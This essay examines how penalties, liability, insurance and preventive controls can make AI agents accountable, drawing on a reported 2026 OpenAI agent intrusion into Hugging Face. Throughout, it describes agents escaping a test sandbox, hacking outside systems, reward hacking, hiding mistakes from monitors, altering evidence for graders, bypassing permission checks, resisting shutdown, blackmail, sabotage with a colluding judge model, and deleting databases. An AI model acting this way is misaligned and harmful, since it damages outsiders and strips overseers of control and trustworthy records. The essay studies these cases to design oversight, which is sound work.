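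If the threat deterred the agent, the agent should split orders less often, especially where it expected a full check. If it split orders just as often but mentioned them less, the threat would have produced only concealment. If the reminder worked as well as the threat, the penalty would have added nothing. This last outcome is quite plausible, because clear instructions and early warnings had large effects without any penalty in Palisade's and Vaid's experiments.

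The agent would also have to believe the threat. Højmark and colleagues used training to change their models' beliefs, partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They give examples, including one in which GPT-5.5 chose the answer it thought the testers wanted. An agent could treat a threat in its instructions the same way. A governor could judge whether London would carry out a threat by looking at what had happened to other governors, but a model has little comparable experience of penalties being carried out.

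Even a successful test of how a model responds to a threat might not stay useful for long. The same instruction to accept shutdown eliminated resistance in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs, and blackmail went from very common to absent within a few generations of Claude. An operator would have to test again after every upgrade, and the new model might be better at recognising the test.

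## Penalties on the people and firms behind an AI agent

If penalties on people can make an AI agent safe, it matters much less whether the agent itself responds to threats. Developers, deployers (the businesses that use the agent) and their staff have money, careers and reputations to lose, and they choose what the agent may do. The law already relies on such people and firms to make autopilots and medical devices safe.

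### The case for leaving the agent out of it

A developer who fears a penalty can do far more to control an agent than a worried minister in London could do to control Frere. London could choose a governor and write him instructions, but it could not retrain him, physically limit him to a list of permitted acts, or read his reasoning while he planned a war. A developer can do all of these to some extent.

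In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use the law on human agents as a list of harms to avoid, then look for ways to avoid them through software instead of incentives and penalties. An AI agent usually deals with other companies' systems through an interface that accepts only certain requests. For example, an airline's interface could refuse an order for a thousand seats, whatever the agent's reason for placing it.

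The intrusion at Hugging Face depended heavily on human choices. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI had told its agents to pursue advanced hacking, had made them less likely to refuse, and had relied on a test environment that failed to contain them. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and the agents had no approved way to give up on one. No monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI later reported that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

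Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling such agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from management's decisions. They warn that investigators who study only the model's behaviour may end up arguing the company's defence.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A business may be liable even without a special law. Desai and Riedl give the example of Air Canada, which was held responsible for a price that its customer-service chatbot had promised a passenger.

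### From a penalty to the agent's next action

A penalty on a firm can change an agent's behaviour only through human decisions. The firm must expect to pay for harm, and a manager must care enough about that to spend money or delay a release. Staff must then give the agent narrower permissions, train it differently or monitor it more closely, and those measures must work when the agent next meets an obstacle.

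Suppose a firm is about to release an agent that can alter its customers' databases, and the agent has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Better monitoring would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 1%, which would prevent $4 million of expected harm. The monitoring is worth buying, but the firm will buy it only if it expects to bear enough of the harm itself.

| What the firm expects after an accident | What monitoring saves the firm | Does it pay $2 million for monitoring? |
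|---|---|---|
| It will pay for all the harm | $4 million | Yes |
| Victims have a 40% chance of proving their case | $1.6 million | No |
| It will split the bill equally with three other firms | $1 million | No |
| It has only $10 million to pay with | $0.4 million | No |

A penalty can also fail to change an agent's behavior even after managers have made the right decision. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent at Anthropic that created helper agents with outdated instructions, which let them bypass the company's permission checks. One of the helpers deleted other jobs, probably by accident. At OpenAI, a monitor took six weeks to catch a model that was writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes, because the monitor covered only 20% of the samples. If developers respond to a penalty by punishing whatever their monitors detect, they may train the agent to hide its misconduct, as in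 the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

Sometimes the chain does seem to work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes steps to strengthen the company's security and monitoring. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI staff must now pause any suspicious activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. OpenAI announced its steps a month before a non-profit sued it over the intrusion, so no court had forced it to act. It may have feared lawsuits, been embarrassed, or learned from the accident. The new rule is useful in any case, but it is evidence for liability only if fear of having to pay helped bring it about.

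### When the firm cannot pay

The firm in the last row of the table is judgment-proof. It is worth $10 million and may cause $100 million of harm, so it weighs at most a tenth of that harm when deciding how careful to be. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because he will lose everything he has either way.

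This distorts decisions about which risks to take and how carefully to manage them. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely. Similarly, a small software firm might let its agent rewrite hospital records when it should have sold a product that could only read them, and then monitor the agent too little.

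The liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. In the example, strict liability would persuade a firm to buy the monitoring only if it had more than $50 million to lose. A negligence rule would lower that threshold to $40 million, because monitoring would then remove the firm's liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what counts as reasonable care. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that AI agents have no established professional standard like those courts can apply to lawyers and brokers.

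The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents. Smaller firms that build products on their models are less able to pay, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt any firm. A rich firm can also shield its assets, for example by running a risky agent through a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, which helps deter harm if the parent controls what the subsidiary does.

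### Insurance and required capital

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses he would never have to pay. Governments therefore often require such insurance, as most American states do for drivers.

Suppose the law required the small firm in the example to buy $100 million of insurance. A fair premium would be $5 million without the monitoring and $1 million with it. The firm would spend $2 million on monitoring to save $4 million on its premium, even though the firm was worth only $10 million.

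This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm is being careful. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing from monitoring. Shavell found that such a firm would take no care, whereas an uninsured one would take some care to protect its own assets. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may not be able to judge how well the plant trains its operators.

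An insurer of AI agents would have a similar difficulty. It could check whether a test environment was cut off from the internet and how much of an agent's work a monitor covered, but it would struggle more to predict whether staff would act on a warning. One of OpenAI's failures was that it did not respond adequately after an internal team noticed problematic behaviour in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the breach. A new model could also change the risk partway through the policy.

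An alternative to compulsory insurance is to bar firms from a risky business unless they own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that required capital can work better when insurers cannot observe care, because firms then have their own money at risk. That money belongs to people who want to keep it, which may not be true of capital held by the AI agent itself.

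But a capital requirement also excludes small firms that could do more good than harm. With monitoring, the small firm in the example would cause only $1 million of expected harm, and its product might be worth far more than that to customers. Shavell concluded that the best requirement is lower than the full harm a firm could cause. In the example, a requirement of a little over $50 million would be enough to make a firm buy the monitoring under strict liability, but only companies much larger than this one could meet it.

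Shavell thought that these requirements mattered less when a firm's likely victims were its own customers, because customers who understand a risk will pay less for the product. Customers may not understand the risks of a new AI agent well, but they can choose whether to buy it. Hugging Face had no such choice, because OpenAI's agents attacked it from a test that it had no part in. Insurance and capital requirements are therefore most useful for agents that can reach outsiders.

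### Whose career is at stake

The career stake that restrained some colonial officials was only partly financial. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, since they may still fear prison. Very few individuals are publicly known to have lost a job or faced a lawsuit or fine because of what an AI agent did, and most of the legal pressure so far has been on companies.

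The best-known lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that sued two OpenAI entities over the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as apparently the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. The non-profit wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group's founder says the law should tie such harms to "a responsible human" or to a company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it, but it doesn't name them as defendants.

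California also sued OpenAI in November. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have also opened inquiries. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. An investigation may worry an executive, but it does not establish fault.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff that autumn, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company accused all three of breaking its rules on handling information and did not link the dismissals to the intrusion. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with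 METR. The three deny wrongdoing and say other employees are now afraid to speak up.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the reasons. But nobody accused the three of letting the company's agents cause harm, so their dismissals are not examples of a company punishing people for that. The dismissals could even make agents harder to control if other employees conclude that working closely with an auditor is dangerous, because the managers who decide what an agent may do depend on such employees to tell them when something is wrong.

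Accidents at smaller companies have mostly led to public embarrassment. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and Nolan (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the main database and all backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the outage lasted 30 hours.

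A junior employee may be easier to punish than a company. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), a start-up fired a developer who had deployed AI-written code that brought down its main system. The company had strongly encouraged staff to use AI tools without providing enough oversight. The record is short and AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of how much the developer could have checked. The case also involves code that a person chose to deploy, rather than an agent acting alone.

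### Blaming the person nearest the agent

A company could easily satisfy public anger by dismissing whoever was watching the agent. But an operator on a night shift who supervises 40 agents, each taking an action every five seconds, would face eight actions a second and could not judge them all. If one agent deleted a database in nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS, it would probably finish before the operator understood what was happening.

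Dismissing that operator would not deter the next one from carelessness, because even a careful operator would have missed the deletion. The new operator might ask for a transfer or stop reporting near misses, but could not make the agents safer. The managers who gave 40 agents permission to delete databases could have made the agents safer, but they would learn from the dismissal that somebody else takes the blame.

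It can still be fair to punish an operator who ignored a clear alarm or switched off a safeguard. Fairness depends on whether the person had the time, information and authority to act differently. In 1879 the opposition similarly blamed ministers as well as Frere, because the ministers had the power to remove him.

### Dividing the duty to prevent harm

Lemieux and Abouzeid assign each party preventive duties based on what it controls. An evaluation partner is an outside organisation that builds or runs tests of an agent, and an operator runs an agent in actual use. Platforms include the websites and software libraries that agents access.

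| Party | What it can control | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, monitoring, and rules for stopping a test | OpenAI did not act adequately on signs of trouble in May |
| Evaluation partner | Isolation of the test, and a clear statement of permitted targets | A partner left internet access open when Claude models were told they had none |
| Operator | Instructions, permissions, and disclosure of who runs the agent | Outdated instructions let Anthropic's helper agents bypass permission checks |
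| Platform | Account checks, outside connections, and response to alarms | Hugging Face's system detected the attack but did not call out its security team |

In their scheme, the developer has the main duty in most cases, and the agent has none because it controls none of the conditions that shaped its conduct. A rule that agents must stop safely therefore obliges developers to train them to do so and reward them for it.

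These are duties to prevent future harm, and Lemieux and Abouzeid keep them separate from blame and legal liability. They stress that a victim who could have stopped an attack did not necessarily have a duty to. Hugging Face's missed alarm therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI.

Dividing responsibility this way would make individual penalties fairer and probably more effective. If a company named the person responsible for each safeguard before a test began, it could later ask whether that person had done the job, and it would be much harder to pick a scapegoat. But someone would have to enforce these duties, because listing them doesn't give anyone a reason to fulfil them.

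### Too many hands

Even when responsibility is clearly divided, some accidents have several causes. Tom's Hardware reported that after the PocketOS deletion, the founder blamed the coding tool Cursor, the Claude model inside it, and the cloud provider Railway, whose system had wiped the backups along with the main database. Each company could argue that there would have been little damage if another had done its job.

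Cheong and colleagues describe this as a general problem with AI agents. One company trains a model, another may host it, a third builds the agent around it, and a user gives the instructions. Few of them leave evidence of how they contributed to a particular action, so a victim may struggle to prove who caused the harm. The rule that makes an employer liable for its employees also fits AI agents badly, because several companies control different parts of the agent and the user cannot see most of them.

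Divided liability weakens incentives even when every company can pay. In the earlier example, a firm that expected to pay a quarter of the damages would not buy monitoring that prevented twice as much harm as it cost. A court could restore the incentive by making the firm best able to prevent the accident pay all the damages. The companies could also sign a contract requiring that firm to reimburse the others, but its promise would be worth little if it was close to bankruptcy.

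### Rewards for speed

A company may understand the risk and still hurry. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

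A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does may still skip monitoring to release its agent sooner. If the monitoring in the earlier example also delayed the release and cost the firm $3 million in profits, the monitoring's total cost would be $5 million, more than the $4 million it saved. If a rival made those profits instead, society would lose much less from the delay than the firm would.

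The manager who sets the release date may have even less reason to wait. Suppose she will receive a $300,000 bonus for releasing the agent on time, which she can do only by skipping the monitoring. Skipping it makes an accident four percentage points more likely. If an accident happens, there is a 50% chance that the board will dismiss her, which would cost her $3 million in future earnings. Skipping the monitoring therefore adds $60,000 to her expected losses, one fifth of the bonus.

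Delaying the manager's bonus would not help much. If she had to wait three years for it and would lose it after an accident, her expected loss would rise by only $12,000, because an accident is unlikely. The board would do better to cancel the bonus of any manager who released the agent without the monitoring, whether or not an accident followed, because she would then gain nothing by skipping the monitoring.

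This is the opposite of judging by outcome, and boards may find it as hard as ministers did, because they would have to punish a manager whose early release had made money and hurt nobody. Directors who want an early release themselves are unlikely to adopt such a rule unless an insurer, a court or a regulator gives them a reason to.

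## When after-the-fact accountability is enough and when prevention is needed

A regulator could order a firm to monitor its agents, instead of relying on the fear of a lawsuit to persuade the board. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares these two ways of reducing accidents. Liability is like after-the-fact review because a firm pays only after it has done harm, while regulation is a form of prevention because it sets requirements beforehand.

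In Shavell's analysis, the better method depends on four factors: whether the government or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to administer. Shavell thought that practice followed these factors fairly well. Courts deal with most ordinary accidents after they happen, while governments regulate activities that could seriously damage health or the environment.

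### From a governor to an AI agent

A governor knew his frontier better than the Colonial Office did, which was a good reason to give him discretion and judge him afterwards. But London knew more about some risks, such as the danger of war with Russia when Frere attacked the Zulus. Knowledge about AI agents is also divided. A developer knows far more than a regulator about how it trained a model, and the business that uses an agent knows which of its databases matter most. This favours letting firms choose their own precautions and holding them liable for the results. It is a much weaker reason to let the agent choose the precautions, because the operator can limit what the agent may do and watch it work.

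The case for prevention gets stronger as the harm grows relative to what anyone responsible can lose. No governor could have paid for a war. The most London could take from him was his career, which might be worth £30,000 to a man like Marsh, while the war cost millions. An AI agent usually has even less to lose, and the firm behind it may be unable to pay damages.

A governor signed his orders, so his superiors in London knew whom to blame, although a victory or a friend in the cabinet might save him from punishment. It can be hard to find out who is responsible for an AI agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but could not identify the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* says current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who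 is legally responsible for the agent. A firm has little reason to fear a lawsuit if it expects that nobody will trace its agent back to it.

After-the-fact review takes little work when harm is rare, because nobody has to investigate until something goes wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this argument about very unlikely accidents, and adds that writing and enforcing regulations takes a lot of time and money. For a colonial government, the bigger problem with prevention was delay. A governor who asked London for permission might wait a year for the answer, and by then he could have lost a port. Home governments probably relied on after-the-fact review more because they had no practical alternative than because it worked well.

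An AI agent's operator can stop an action before it happens. Software can check in a fraction of a second whether an agent has permission to open a file, and a human approver can often answer within minutes. Prevention makes sense when checks are quick and easy and agents have little to lose and are hard to trace, although firms may know better than governments which checks to use.

### What an approval is worth

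Suppose each action a business's AI agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. Having a person approve every action would cost $2 per action and halve the risk. If the harm would cost $5 million, approval prevents $2.50 of expected harm per action and is worth paying for. If the harm would cost $500,000, approval prevents only $0.25 per action and is a waste of money. Approval breaks even when the harm would cost $4 million.

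An employee in the same job might cause less harm because he fears losing his career. If four-fifths of the risk comes from deliberate shortcuts and fear of dismissal prevents all of them, the remaining risk of a $5 million harm is one in five million. Approval would then prevent only $0.50 of expected harm.

| Who acts | Possible harm | Expected harm per action | What approval prevents | Worth $2? |
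|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with nothing to lose | $5 million | $5.00 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Agent with nothing to lose | $500,000 | $0.50 | $0.25 | No |
| Employee who fears dismissal | $5 million | $1.00 | $0.50 | No |

An employee's career stake prevents $4 of expected harm per action even without approvals, and it costs the business little because the business would pay the employee a salary anyway. With an agent that has no such stake, the business must prevent that harm another way or accept it. It therefore has reason to pay for approvals that would be excessive for a trustworthy employee, who would need them only if the possible harm exceeded $20 million.

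The example overstates how much career stakes reduce risk. Fear of dismissal does not prevent honest mistakes, and it did not stop Frere. If it prevented only a tenth of the risk, approval would still save $2.25 per action, so it would be worth requiring for the employee too.

Requiring approval for every action is also a crude form of prevention. Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions, such as deleting records or sending money, carry 90% of the risk. Requiring approval for only those actions would cost $20,000 a year and prevent $2.25 million of expected harm. If the possible harm were only $500,000, it would still prevent $225,000 of expected harm. The operator would have to know which actions were dangerous, but not exactly how an agent might misuse them.

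### What happened before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of late review, because both companies investigated it in detail. It began during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, whose technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Some agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
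| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test that is still running, and let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
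| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

OpenAI found out a week after the agents had finished. That was very quick compared with colonial reviews, but the agents had needed only three days to do the work.

The investigators reconstructed what the agents had done and searched millions of records of earlier model runs. They found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, for example, had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a good score, which made such behaviour more likely in future. The test's unsolved tasks had made things worse. They made up about a fifth of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

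Some of the damage was repairable. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began to rebuild the affected systems. Hugging Face replaced stolen passwords and keys. But the agents had also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and a later review cannot make copied code private again.

An earlier barrier, such as OpenAI's current monitoring, could have made more difference. After the event, OpenAI had a second model review some of the agents' actions, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. In some experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. OpenAI made these estimates itself, when it already knew what to look for.

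OpenAI had left out many of these safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. A company that tests dangerous abilities this way cannot count on the agent to hold back, so it needs stronger barriers around the agent. The report acknowledges this and describes new layers of isolation, designed so that if one fails, the others should still hold.

Staff had an alarm on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop the test, so a better alarm would not have been enough. The most useful missing barrier was probably a rule requiring them to stop it until they understood what the agents were doing. They might then have discovered how the agents were sharing information, which the security managers still did not understand in early July. Frere's alarming dispatches to ministers also did not lead anyone to intervene.

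Some of Shavell's factors favoured liability in this case. OpenAI knew more about its models than any regulator did, and it could have paid for the damage. One accident doesn't prove that liability fails, because even a careful firm will have some accidents, but the earlier warnings make it hard to attribute this one to bad luck.

### Limiting what one agent can do alone

DeBardeleben proposes that operators treat AI agents like other critical infrastructure. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires and should test changes in a disposable copy of the system. It should stop when it is unclear whether it has authority to act. Operators should be able to undo its actions and shut it down from outside.

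Most of this is ordinary engineering, and it can matter more than the model's quality. DeBardeleben suggests that a weaker model that can only submit its work for review may be safer than a stronger one with poor records and direct access to everything.

DeBardeleben's central proposal is that no process should be the only one to approve or audit the actions it proposes. In the earlier example of a failing physics simulation, one agent would suggest a change and another would examine it together with the evidence. Sensitive changes would need further approval, perhaps from a person. Later, an auditor would review the whole series of changes, because each might seem reasonable even if together they had removed most of the safety checks.

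A case described by Lemieux and Abouzeid shows the value of an independent approver. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested agents whose internet access was intentional. Some invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so the attempt did no harm. A reviewer who judged by outcome might have ignored it. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that prevention has to judge the means instead, because nobody knows the outcome when it is time to act.

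Separating the proposer from the approver fails if both have the same blind spots. DeBardeleben cites an Anthropic simulation in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. The AI judge reviewing the agent's work shared its objection and chose not to report the sabotage. Using a model from another company may help, but models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. An approver that sees different information and has no stake in finishing the task helps more.

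### Reporting laws and the case for going further

A firm can adopt these measures voluntarily, but it may be in too much of a hurry to do so. American state laws for the largest AI developers rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both require developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and system cards that assess individual models. Developers must also report serious incidents.

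In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for a federal law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Lifland (2026) quotes and assesses the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Stage | California and New York | Amodei's proposals |
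|---|---|---|
| Before training or internal use | A published safety framework | A risk assessment for each new frontier model |
| Before release | A published system card | Compulsory testing by the government or testers it licenses, and a government power to block the model |
| During development | Little outside control | Independent evaluators inside the company, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve later ones |
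| After an incident | A report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York | Public disclosure of serious incidents |

The state laws would probably not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection, well within either deadline. A duty to report would have helped only if it had covered the warnings in May, June and early July, and if someone had acted on them. The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act's fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the developers it covers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

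Testing before release would also have come too late, because the accident happened during a test and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Amodei's proposals are more relevant because they also cover training and internal use. An independent evaluator with the same access as employees might have asked why staff had let the test continue in June. But that evaluator would have needed the power to stop the test, or a way to reach someone who had it.

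In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone, and that a company should be liable for carelessness even if it has complied with every regulation. This makes sense because rules cannot cover every risk, and liability gives a firm a reason to deal with a danger that it knows about but its regulator has missed.

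### The costs of too much prevention

Prevention takes time, which matters to companies racing each other. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a more advanced model in research to improve later ones.

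A delay may improve safety less than its cost suggests. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. The same group modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days and estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they exclude any benefit from Anthropic using the six weeks to protect its model better. They still suggest that a regulator should ask how a company will use a delay, as well as how long it will last.

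Prevention also requires somebody to decide which models are too dangerous. Lifland supports giving government the power to block models but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A regulator who fears blame for approving a harmful model may also block useful ones, since far fewer people will notice the loss of a useful model than the damage from a harmful one.

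An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that regulators should act where the benefits of regulation exceed its costs, instead of trying to eliminate risk. It also argues that they should set performance goals instead of relying on rigid technical standards. The approval example supports weighing costs against benefits, since paying $2 to prevent $0.25 of harm would be wasteful. Performance goals are harder to apply to AI agents, because a firm can meet them for a long time before a rare disaster reveals that its precautions were poor. With a technical standard, a regulator can check today whether an agent can delete a hospital's backups.

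Approvals can also become a formality. A person who approves 200 actions a day handles about 50,000 a year. If one action in a million is harmful, that person will see one every twenty years on average, and will probably have stopped reading carefully long before then. If careless approval reduces the risk of a $5 million harm by only a tenth, it saves an average of $0.50 per action and is no longer worth $2. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% of actions works better, partly because a reviewer who checked all 10,000 of them would see a harmful one about once a year.

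The most easily overlooked drawback of prevention is that the agent can't use its own judgment. Suppose an agent looks after a hospital's vaccine freezers and one begins to fail at two in the morning. If the agent has to wait until eight for permission to switch on the backup freezer, the vaccines will spoil. Switching it on costs little and is easy to reverse, so the hospital should let the agent do it immediately and review the decision in the morning. But the agent should wait for a pharmacist's approval before destroying vaccines that may have become too warm, because nobody can undo that.

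After-the-fact review is usually enough for actions like switching on the freezer, even if the agent has nothing to lose, because a mistake does little harm and people can correct it before it matters. DeBardeleben similarly argues that control should depend on how much an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo, so a program that only reads and summarises records needs few restrictions. Prevention is more important when an action could do serious harm that nobody can reverse.

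Operators can also leave room for useful departures from the rules. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that people can review an unexpected action and let it stand if it proves valuable, provided the agent acted openly, stayed within its stated task, left a record and allowed an accountable person to overrule it. They stress that openness alone does not excuse an action that was unauthorised or harmed an outsider. This would give an agent some of the freedom that a good governor needed, without letting it act like a governor who started a war and explained it afterwards.

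### What late review can do without deterrence

When a harmful agent is still running, late review can remove it. Unlike a recalled governor, though, an agent can have other copies that keep running after it is removed. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the intrusion, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, about 700 agents took part in the attack, so shutting down one or two would have achieved little.

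Operators must also deal with what an agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in an internal service and used it to take control of the service again.

Victims can receive compensation even if the agent that harmed them feared nothing. A court can make a solvent firm pay for lost business and for the time a victim's staff spent on repairs. Compensation may also make later cases easier to decide. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that once the public knows about agents exceeding their instructions, a firm that deploys an agent ought to foresee that kind of harm. It is therefore easier to show that a firm was careless if it ignored published accidents, which helps courts in a field with few professional standards.

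Late review of AI agents most improves on late review of governors in correcting faults. When London learned from one governor's mistake, it had to write to the others and hope they took the advice. A developer that finds a fault in how it trained a model can fix it in the next one, and every copy of the new model will have the fix. OpenAI, for example, plans to change rewards that encouraged cheating and to train its models to be more honest about their failures.

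Correction requires an accurate record of what went wrong. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter evidence of cheating to fool the automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Before anything goes wrong, therefore, operators need to set up logs that the agent cannot alter.
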